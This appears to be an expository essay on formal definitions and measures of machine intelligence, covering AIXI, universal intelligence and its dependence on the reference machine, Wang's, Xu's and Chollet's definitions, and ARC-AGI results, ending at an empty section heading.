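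To see how the two parts work together, suppose an agent has two buttons and only two hypotheses remain. Under both, the left button gives a reward of 0.05 each time. The right button gives no reward under a 3-bit hypothesis and 0.1 under a 5-bit hypothesis. If both hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well, the simpler one is four times as likely, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

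With ten rounds left, pressing the left button every time earns 0.5. The agent could instead try the right button first and go back to the left one if it gets nothing. This earns 0.45 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.56, so AIXI tries the right button. With only three rounds left, staying with the left button earns 0.15 and trying the right one first earns an average of 0.14, so AIXI presses left and never finds out what the right button does. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it explores only when it expects the information to increase its total reward.

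AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, which can be shown by imagining a lottery that selects an environment with probability equal to its weight and places the agent there without revealing which one it is. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the remaining probability goes to an environment that gives no reward.) An agent's expected reward in this lottery is the weighted average of its values in all the environments, which is Υ. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest expected reward in the lottery, so no agent can have a higher Υ.

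The argument does not require the score to be a sum of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to other ways of scoring a whole history, including some that do not use rewards. An optimal policy still exists if the scoring is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the score only slightly.

### What AIXI's optimality amounts to

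AIXI can do worse than other agents in a particular environment. In the game with the $10 notes, it would probably answer yes in the thirteenth round. It does better on the weighted average across environments, and researchers have tried to prove something stronger.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter reported a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. They regarded such results as evidence that agents with very high universal intelligence are extremely powerful. Later work weakened this evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but this turned out to be false for some choices of the initial weights. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn about better actions. Leike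 and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that discounts the future is always somewhat like an agent with only a few rounds left, because it has to start collecting reward before it has explored enough.

AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, including one that always takes the same action, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents. For any policy, some computable environment rewards exactly what that policy does and punishes any departure from it, so a policy that acts differently there does worse.

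These results don't affect the claim that AIXI has the highest Υ, but that claim follows from the definitions. One could choose different weights and define an agent that was best under them in the same way, so calling AIXI the most intelligent agent is only as meaningful as the weights.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

Each hypothesis's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Running every possible program and keeping the ones that reproduce the agent's experience would not solve this, because some programs would run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can distinguish these from slow ones.

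Planning would be infeasible in practice even if the weights were known. With two possible actions and two possible observations in each round, looking 20 rounds ahead means considering 4²⁰ sequences, or about a trillion.

Some incomputable quantities can still be approximated in the limit, which means that a program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that even this is impossible for AIXI as Hutter originally defined it for an unlimited future. One difficulty is that two actions may have exactly the same value. AIXI can take either, but a program that keeps refining its estimates may never establish that they are tied. Leike and Hutter avoided this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. With this change and a slightly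 different definition of value, a program can approximate a nearly optimal AIXI in the limit.

No computable agent reaches AIXI's score, but some come arbitrarily close. Under discounting, rewards after a certain round hardly affect the score, so an agent could store AIXI's responses to every possible history up to that round in a table and act arbitrarily afterwards. Leike and Hutter use this construction to prove that such agents exist. The proof gives no practical way to build one, because filling in the table requires knowing AIXI's responses.

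Researchers have also built much cruder approximations. The best known, MC-AIXI, replaces the mixture of all programs with a limited class of models and samples possible futures instead of considering them all. Hutter reports that it learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules.

### The case for a general measure

An IQ score compares a person with other people, which would be awkward for machines whose abilities may differ by orders of magnitude and change every year. The designers of an IQ test must also decide how much verbal, visual and logical problems count, and Legg and Hutter argue that these decisions reflect the designers' culture and theories of intelligence. Universal intelligence gives each agent an absolute score and relies on computation rather than on such decisions. Every general model of computation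 proposed so far has the same power, which suggests that computation is not just the product of a particular culture. Legg and Hutter also doubt that a well-defined measure could be any broader, because a broader one would have to assess performance on problems that no computer can pose.

These arguments support the choice of environments better than the choice of weights. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect simple machines to give consistent results for highly intelligent agents. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies a further assumption, that performances in different environments are comparable enough to add up. The limit on total reward puts all the values between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.6 is as much of an achievement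 in one environment as in another.

### Should a definition be testable?

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, and some people think a definition of intelligence should be one that researchers can apply. Legg and Hutter reply by comparing their definition with that of randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity, which means that no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a number of statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition of randomness, a sequence with an obvious pattern could be constructed to pass them all and would count as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define the ideal and then improve the tests.

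Fixed tests are a problem for AI too, because a machine can be built to pass them. Legg and Hutter describe a machine that is only a collection of algorithms for common IQ questions. It might get a respectable IQ score but be next to useless for anything else. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) starts from Υ but replaces it with a weighted average over a finite set of tasks, because Υ is practically uncomputable. The resulting measure is usable, but a designer can build a system for exactly those tasks.

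Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but finite tests provide evidence about it by limiting the scores an agent could have. Suppose a tester has tried only the three environments in the earlier example. Their weights total about 0.41, so all the untested environments together can add at most 0.59 to an agent's score. The generalist's full score must lie between 0.24 and 0.84, and the specialist's between 0.07 and 0.66. Because these ranges overlap, the tester couldn't tell which agent is more intelligent, but testing more environments would narrow the ranges.

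In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical test by sampling random programs in a tiny programming language and using them as environments. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so they did not need to compute K to weight the environments. They discarded programs that ran for too long and reversed the rewards in half of the trials so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

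On runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected. From lowest to highest score, they were the random agent, one that only tracked the average reward of each action, three increasingly sophisticated versions of a standard learning algorithm, and MC-AIXI. MC-AIXI also scored higher when it did more planning. This is some evidence that the measure gives sensible results beyond the hand-picked games in the ladder, but the expected order was the researchers' own judgment, and they tried only one reference machine with minor variations.

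The test also required Legg and Veness to choose a run length, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary. They had to fix the length because they could not know whether a random program would respect the limit on total reward. Their choice affected the ranking, because MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead on shorter runs.

### A scale for AGI and ASI

Legg and Hutter still use the measure. They co-authored the 2026 study by Genewein and colleagues, which treats Υ as the scale on which AGI, ASI and AIXI lie, with AIXI at the upper end. The study describes this use as "not literal". It places AGI and ASI by comparing them with humans and with large groups of human experts, and gives no value of Υ for either. The formula supplies the idea of a continuum with a theoretical maximum, but this alone does not show how quickly AI could approach that maximum.

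Genewein and colleagues also caution against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI begins with no experience, so a fair comparison would either use the model's architecture and training algorithm or first give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialized system may do better on particular benchmarks, though they expect AIXI to overtake it eventually as the set of tasks becomes broader. AIXI's own program is not among the computable environments it considers, so the theory does not cover an AIXI that has to reason about itself.

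## How the choice of environments and weights changes the ranking

Anyone who averages an agent's performance over many environments has to decide how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter called weighting different abilities a fundamental problem for human intelligence tests, and expected the same problem in their own definition. Giving every environment the same weight makes all agents equally intelligent.

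### Why equal weights don't work

Suppose an agent sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and earns a reward for predicting the third. Of the eight possible sequences, an agent that repeats the last bit it saw is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and an agent that predicts the opposite is right for the other four. Every other rule also gets four right, because each pair of opening bits is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. A clever agent therefore has no advantage over a foolish one.

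The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997, establish the same result for search methods.

Suppose that 000 and 111 have a weight of 0.3 each and the other six sequences share the remaining 0.4. The agent that repeats the last bit scores about 0.73, and its opposite scores about 0.27. If 001 and 110 have the heavy weights instead, the scores swap. Uneven weights therefore allow one agent to beat another on average, but which one wins depends on the weights.

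Kolmogorov complexity seems to provide uneven weights without relying on anyone's opinion of which tasks matter. But somebody has to choose the reference machine.

### The same agents on another machine

In the earlier example, the shortest programs for three environments were 2, 3 and 5 bits long, and the generalist easily beat the specialist. On another machine with a built-in instruction for the specialist's environment, the lengths could be 4, 5 and 1 bits.

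| | Original machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Program lengths (bits) | 2, 3, 5 | 4, 5, 1 |
| Weights | 0.25, 0.125, 0.03125 | 0.0625, 0.03125, 0.5 |
| Specialist's score | 0.069 | 0.509 |
| Generalist's score | 0.244 | 0.356 |

The order reverses even though neither agent has changed and no program's length has changed by more than 4 bits. A translator program limits these changes in length, but that is not very reassuring because the weights depend exponentially on complexity. A difference of 4 bits changes a weight by a factor of 16, and 100 bits by a factor of about 10³⁰.

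Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. Someone trying to raise an agent's score would work on whichever kind counted more. Legg and Veness also considered a machine that resembles the real world, which would weight each challenge by how often an agent would meet it. This would bring their measure close to Goertzel's, which uses deliberately chosen distributions. They used a very simple machine instead because realistic ones are much harder to develop.

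### Bad priors

AIXI uses the same kind of weights as its prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it has any experience. Leike and Hutter showed that a poor choice of universal Turing machine can badly distort these weights.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow almost any policy a computer can carry out, such as always pressing the left of two buttons. The prior includes an added hypothesis under which the world behaves as AIXI would otherwise expect while it presses left, but gives no further reward once it presses right. Suppose this hypothesis has 100 times the weight of all AIXI's ordinary hypotheses together. AIXI then believes with 99% probability that pressing right would end all its rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected value of pressing right is at most about 0.01, so AIXI keeps pressing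 left as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Experience never corrects the error, because the added hypothesis and the ordinary ones make the same predictions until AIXI presses right.

The policy can be a poor one. If it predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will get a third of the bits right and do worse than random guessing.

The "indifference prior" makes every policy optimal for an agent that lives for a fixed number of rounds. On the machine that produces this prior, each program begins with a string of bits specifying the rounds in which the environment swaps the agent's two actions. All such strings are equally common, so both actions have the same average result. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, from taking any action.

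These constructions also affect universal intelligence scores. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights. Changing the weights can also lower the score of an unchanged AIXI. Suppose an environment with 99% of the weight gives no reward ever if the agent begins with AIXI's usual first action, and the maximum reward if it begins with any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of machine.

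Legg and Veness suggested that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score well on any machine if they could first practice on sample environments. Practice should help with the rigged measure, because AIXI would repeatedly see its usual first action fail. It probably wouldn't help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which would keep to its policy as long as that policy earned a little reward.

### Are these machines too contrived to matter?

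Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and nobody would choose one for a real test, but it is hard to define what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that can run an ordinary machine's programs with a short translator. This would not exclude a machine with the dogmatic prior described above, which needs only about 7 extra bits to run those programs. The translator that lets the ordinary machine run the dogmatic machine's programs can also be fairly short if the policy is simple. Somebody would also have to choose the ordinary machine.

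Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by looking for a stable set of probabilities over all universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such set exists.

The results show that the definition permits absurd rankings, but not that sensible-looking machines disagree much in practice. That is a question for experiments.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

AIXI has the highest universal intelligence only when AIXI and the measure use the same machine. No agent can eventually perform as well as possible in every computable environment, which would be a guarantee that holds on every machine. A weaker guarantee requires the shortfall from the best possible performance to disappear on average over time. AIXI does not satisfy this, but an agent named BayesExp does because it has an extra exploration component. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions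 another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true.

Leike and Hutter doubt that the weaker guarantee is a good standard. An agent can meet it by walking into a trap, a part of the environment that it can never leave and where even the best policy earns almost nothing. Once trapped, the agent performs as well as it can from where it is. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose an extremely large amount of reward.

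Some positive results still hold for narrower classes of environment. If AIXI maximizes only its next reward, it succeeds at predicting sequences, because possible later punishments don't affect its choices. In one class of environments, the agent can always return to any situation, so no mistake is permanent. An agent that plans as AIXI does eventually acts optimally in these environments if it looks further and further ahead.

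Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the reference machine. Genewein and colleagues call Universal AI, the endpoint of machine intelligence, "theoretically well understood". These statements are compatible because AIXI is well defined once someone has chosen a reference machine. However, the intelligence scale has no single endpoint, because it depends on that choice.

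### Tests on random environments

Legg and Veness named their practical version of universal intelligence the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Its formula is a plain average, since the random sampling already favors short programs:

AIQ(π) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

where Rᵢ is the total reward that the agent with policy π collects from the i-th randomly sampled program.

The reference machine was an extended version of BF, a programming language with eight instructions for moving along a tape, changing a symbol, reading, writing and looping. A program could run for 1,000 steps in each round, and about 90% of programs finished within the limit. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs in each test. Legg and Veness got qualitatively the same results when they used tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, and when they reversed the order of rewards and observations on the tape.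 They were encouraged that the first machine they tried had worked, but they called dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure.

Random programs also don't look much like the tasks people care about. Almost 40% of the acceptable programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, and many with about 30 seemed incomprehensible.

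In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" intelligence test, which an examiner can stop at any point and still get a score. According to Legg and Veness, they wanted to measure humans, machines and even extraterrestrial life without favoring humans. They too proposed sampling environments, and suggested giving an agent that acts at random a score of zero.

In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues ran a related test on humans and a program. Legg and Veness report that the environments had 3, 6 or 9 randomly connected states, and that rewards and punishments moved through the states along a fixed random path. Insa-Cabrera's team estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a file-compression program. Humans did no better than simple Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each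 state.

Few people would conclude that the program is as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspect that the simple random patterns in these environments suit algorithms better than humans. This is plausible, and it means a test designed to avoid favoring humans may favor algorithms instead.

### Versions for language models

Two research projects from 2026 show how differently language models fare when the reference machine changes from a tiny computer to another language model.

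In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) used a machine with five instructions, ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, and weighted them by length. They could then calculate exactly what an ideal reasoner with those weights would predict from a few examples of a program's inputs and outputs. Language models saw similar examples and had to predict the next output.

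The best models gave the right answer up to 92% of the time. But of the 46 models whose probabilities the researchers could read, 45 were further from the ideal reasoner than a baseline that, at every step, gives equal probability to 0, 1 and stopping. GPT-5.6-sol answered 86% of the questions correctly but scored 0.33 on a scale where the baseline gets 0.5 and the ideal reasoner gets 1.

The low scores don't show that the models reason badly, because nobody told them which machine produced the examples. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that the gap reflects both how well a model learns from evidence and what it expects at the start. The ideal reasoner's expectations depend on the design of its machine. The machine's tape starts with zeros, which makes zeros easier to print, so the first bit of the output would be a 1 only 28% of the time. The researchers had to correct for this. They also selected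 the test problems, so the ideal reasoner was not always right about them. When it gave at least a 50% probability that an output was about to end, the output ended 20% of the time. The models' average estimate of 24% was much closer.

Another finding depends less on the choice of weights. After seeing an additional example, the models lost about one correct answer for every two they gained. The ideal reasoner lost one for every nine it gained, and always recovered it. An ideal reasoner with any prior keeps a correct answer once all the hypotheses it still considers possible agree on it, so the models' frequent reversals are better evidence of a weakness in learning.

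*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) instead uses language models as the reference machines, and the "programs" are English phrases. A test-taker might have to continue the list "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which a phrase such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" explains. That phrase is a short program for a machine that has learned geography from text, but a machine with five instructions would need a very long program to produce the same list.

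The difficulty of continuing a sequence is

Kt = min { c(p) + log₂ τ(p) },

where p is a phrase that makes the reference model continue the sequence correctly, c(p) is the phrase's cost in bits, and τ(p) is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes. A phrase costs less if the model considers it likely after seeing the start of the sequence. The formula counts running time as well as length.

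Hernández-Orallo also requires that no other explanation of similar complexity predicts a different continuation. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement because it fits both the rule "the nth letter n times", which continues with c, and the rule "one a, then each letter twice", which continues with d.

Of 151 generated sequences, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B as the reference model. Twelve other language models then tried them, and success fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other reference models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, which provides some evidence about how much the choice of reference model matters. The same six models lead on all three, and the same two come last, but some close rankings change. With Qwen3-14B, GPT-5.6-sol's estimated success rate stays above two thirds up to a difficulty of 129 bits, compared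 with 116 for Claude Fable 5.1. With Phi-4, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 130 bits to 125. Only 38 sequences passed the checks with Phi-4, so these small differences may be noise. The three reference models also learned from similar kinds of text, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the ranking holds across reference models.

Both tests require prediction but no exploration. Legg and Veness considered an earlier sequence test incomplete for this reason. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the agent model by using new games that a language model invented and programmed, with opponents trained by self-play. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7% to 9% of their games, and the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31% to 36%. These models are now old, so we can infer little about current AI from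 the figures. The weights in this test are implicit, since they depend on which games the language model tends to invent.

### Does general intelligence exist?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks that human intelligence only seems general. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that he called it "quite specialized" at an event in Paris and described "AGI" as a misnomer. Later, in December 2025, when he was leaving Meta, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025). He gave the example of chess, in which humans cannot remember and search enough positions to play as well as computers.

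Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes the exchange. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialize to some degree, but he argued that human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable if given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

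LeCun and three colleagues answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

The disagreement is largely about weights and resources. Hassabis's standard ignores limits on resources, which makes it easy to meet. With unlimited time and paper, a person could work through a chess program's calculations by hand and play as well as the program, but that doesn't make the person good at chess under tournament conditions. The "tiny sliver" argument counts all possible problems equally. By that standard, no finite system could be general, and by the no-free-lunch theorems, no system would be better than another on average. If simple or useful problems count for more,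 the sliver that humans can handle might account for much of the total weight.

Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible, because finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave almost nothing for each. But an agent doesn't have to spread its resources evenly. The weights in universal intelligence have a finite total, so some finite set of environments carries 99% of it, and an agent could concentrate on those. There may be far too many of them to master in practice, so the objection is partly right about the difficulty of building an agent with a near-perfect score. The definition can still compare agents that score much lower.

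Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different target, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this ability could adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. The measure is how quickly a system learns new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized systems to perform better because training on many tasks can make a system worse at each. They cite AlphaFold, which made large gains by concentrating on predicting protein structures. They think separate systems should handle tasks as different as protein folding and folding laundry.

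Specialization is a reasonable goal for the finished systems, but the system that learns to produce them would have to be very general. Being able to surpass humans at anything they can do is a stricter requirement than Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI, which is matching the median human on most cognitive tasks.

The new target, speed of adaptation, also requires weighting tasks by usefulness. Suppose system A learns to predict protein structures in 2 days and to fold laundry in 20, while system B needs 8 days for each. If the tasks are equally useful, A takes 11 days on average and B takes 8, so B adapts faster. If predicting protein structures accounts for 80% of the usefulness, A's weighted average falls to 5.6 days and A adapts faster. Goldfeder and colleagues leave the definition of usefulness to others and call it largely orthogonal to their argument, but in this example that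 definition determines which system is more intelligent.

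## Definitions that count learning speed and limited resources

Universal intelligence gives the same score to any two agents that always act alike. Suppose one player of the Two Coins Game bases each guess on a tally of past tosses. Another player uses a table that lists the first player's guess for every possible history of the first 20 rounds. The tally takes a few lines of code, while the table needs about 1.7 billion entries because each round can end in three ways. Both players collect the same rewards over the 20 rounds, so a score that depends only on behavior cannot distinguish them.

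An agent that learns slowly scores lower on Υ because it collects little reward until it has learned. But the score doesn't depend on how much computing the agent uses, or on whether it worked out its responses or received them from its builder. Legg and Hutter intended this, writing that adding resource limits to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong" because people do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources. Wang answers that all the intelligence tests he knows of have a time limit, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best. Ordinary usage gives each side some support. People admire a chess player who finds the winning move in a minute more than one who needs a day, but they don't consider a player less intelligent for having a large brain.

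### Adaptation when knowledge and resources run short

In Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, knowledge is insufficient when the system doesn't know a procedure that solves its problem perfectly. Resources are insufficient when it knows one but cannot afford to run it. Wang turns this into three constraints on the system:

- It is finite. Its speed and memory are roughly constant, and it has to manage them rather than merely spend them. This excludes AIXI.
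- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and each has a deadline or at least some urgency. This excludes a program that takes one problem at a time and runs until it finishes. In the coin game, even a perfect forecast is worthless once the coins have settled.
- It is open. It accepts tasks with any content, as long as it can read them, including tasks beyond its skills and news that contradicts its beliefs. This excludes a chess program, whose designers settled in advance what it could be asked.

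"Insufficient" is stronger than "limited". A pocket calculator has very limited resources, but they are enough for the sums it accepts. The economist Herbert Simon described human rationality as "bounded", and Wang objects that a system could fit that description by rejecting every task it can't already handle.

Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict the future and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands. It has to happen within the lifetime of one system, so evolution by natural selection does not count. The term describes the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a player has learned to guess "2" because its two coins nearly always land heads, and somebody then swaps them for a pair that nearly always land tails. Guessing "2" now loses the player money, but Wang would still call what it learned adaptive because the evidence supported it. Legg and Hutter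 reached a similar conclusion about the player who answers yes in the thirteenth round and gets shot.

Wang treats a fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence, and calls it instinct in animals and computation in computers. A fixed ability is often better, because it is simpler and more efficient in an environment that hardly changes. Intelligence is useful when the environment changes, but not too fast or too radically, and nothing works in a completely unpredictable one.

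The lookup table's guesses change with experience, so a definition that required adaptation but allowed unlimited memory would have no good reason to exclude it. Limited resources disqualify the table. Extending it from 20 rounds to 40 would take about 3.5 billion times as many entries, and it would still cover only one game, while the tally-keeper can go on indefinitely with the same few lines.

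Wang also objects that AIXI's theory treats the environment as a fixed probability distribution that the agent's actions cannot change. This is only partly fair, because although Legg and Hutter's model fixes the rule that produces the environment's responses, those responses can depend on everything the agent has done. For example, an agent can burn a bridge and later find it gone.

Wang treats intelligence as a matter of degree but offers no formula for it. One system is more intelligent than another if it can acquire knowledge in more forms, reorganize it in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently, and a system may do better on one of these criteria and worse on another. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) notes that a property can allow comparisons without being measurable, either because some pairs can't be ranked or because there is no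 natural unit. His definition therefore doesn't provide the single number that predictions of an intelligence explosion depend on.

### Xu's restatement and the replies to Wang

Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, looked for the minimum that AGI researchers could agree on. Xu starts from two axioms, that an intelligent system can learn and that it has limited memory and speed. From these, Xu defines intelligence as the capability to adapt to an environment using limited resources, and general intelligence as the capability to do so in an open environment, where nobody has listed the problems in advance and patterns the system relied on may stop holding.

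Xu considers this definition of general intelligence almost equivalent to Wang's. The definition of plain intelligence is more lenient. It requires only limited resources, because Xu wanted ordinary machine learning to qualify. According to Xu, a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence during training but not during testing, when it has stopped adapting. A brute-force search program never shows intelligence, however hard the problems it solves, but a microbe may if it can learn.

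Xu's definition also requires the system to satisfy a set of "principles", which Xu leaves unspecified. These cover everything else that researchers dispute, such as whether an AGI must work in real time or have particular cognitive functions. This makes the definition easier to agree on, but mostly because it leaves those disputes unresolved.

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published several replies to Wang in 2020. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept much of the definition but suggest that success at tasks should play a slightly larger part, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Their suggestion has merit because Wang's definition, taken literally, covers a system that faithfully adjusts to its experience but never gets anything done. Xu's version partly addresses this problem by requiring performance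 to improve, by some metric, while the environment is relatively stable.

Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, calls Wang's article thoughtful but, as the title indicates, prefers a definition that covers more kinds of research. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complains that Wang set out to define a research area but defined only intelligence. This matters for deciding what counts as AI research, but much less for building a system that meets Wang's standard.

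### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalize. He also gave a formula for it. Chollet argued that skill alone reveals little about a system, because a developer can produce any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data.

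In simplified notation, a system's score on one task is

w · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E),

and its intelligence is the average of these scores over the chosen tasks. The sum runs over the courses of training C that bring the system to a required level of skill. The symbols have these meanings:

- P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution's information that the system contains before training.
- E is experience, the relevant information in the training that is new to the system, again as a share of the solution's information. If the system fails to absorb a lesson and needs it again, the lesson counts again.
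- G is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that someone would still have to specify after receiving both the untrained system and the simplest program that handles the training examples.
- p(C) is the probability of the training course, and w is the value placed on the skill.

Chollet measures the shares with Kolmogorov complexity. If S is the shortest solution that reaches the required skill, then

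P = 1 − K(S | system) / K(S),

where K(S | system) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can consult the untrained system. If the system is no help, this length equals K(S) and P is 0. If the system already contains the solution, the length is close to zero and P is close to 1.

Suppose systems A and B end up equally good at a new card game. For both, P is 0.1 and G is 0.6. A needs to see a set of sample hands only once, so its E is 0.2. B learns nothing from the set until the fourth time it sees it, so its E is 0.8. If w is 1 and each system has only one possible course of training, A scores 0.6/0.3 = 2 and B scores 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. By this measure, A is three times as intelligent as B, even though they are equally skilled. A lookup table that already contained the right play for every hand would score zero, because it would have nothing left to generalize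 and its G would be 0.

As with universal intelligence, nobody can compute the formula exactly, and someone has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet recommended tasks that humans can do, which makes the measure more useful for comparisons with people but less universal. The formula also counts information but not computation. If A needed a data center to learn from its sample hands and B needed only a phone, A's and B's scores would not change. Chollet mentioned efficiency in computing, time and energy as possible additions. Efficient pragmatic general intelligence, by contrast, divides by computational resources but ignores how much the designers built in.

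### The ARC-AGI tests

Along with his definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. Vakde explains in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the puzzles share some concepts but each has its own rule, so a solver can't just reuse an old solution. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, about things like objects, shapes and counting. This design is meant to keep P low and G high in the formula.

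ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the tests, presents them as a measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills. In 2025 it introduced ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the same format but uses puzzles meant to resist brute force. The competition limits entrants' spending on computing to $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private puzzles at 20 cents each.

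*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later, a system by Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with a score of 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that developers can't train on them. People have solved all the games, and human testers' results provide a baseline for how many actions a game should take.

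Language models did very badly at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model that was otherwise so capable. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

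That score depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores what the model keeps between moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. The gap between the two is large:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
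|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | not reported |

These models run on their developers' computers. Tufa Labs won the competition for systems that run offline on limited hardware, scoring 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. No one has yet won the $700,000 grand prize for that test.

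In the September results, GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000. With the standard harness, the run at maximum reasoning effort scored 62.7% for about $26,000, while the run at medium effort scored 38.6% for about $48,000. The maximum-effort run cost less because the model reasoned more before each move and so needed fewer moves.

### Do the scores measure what Chollet defined?

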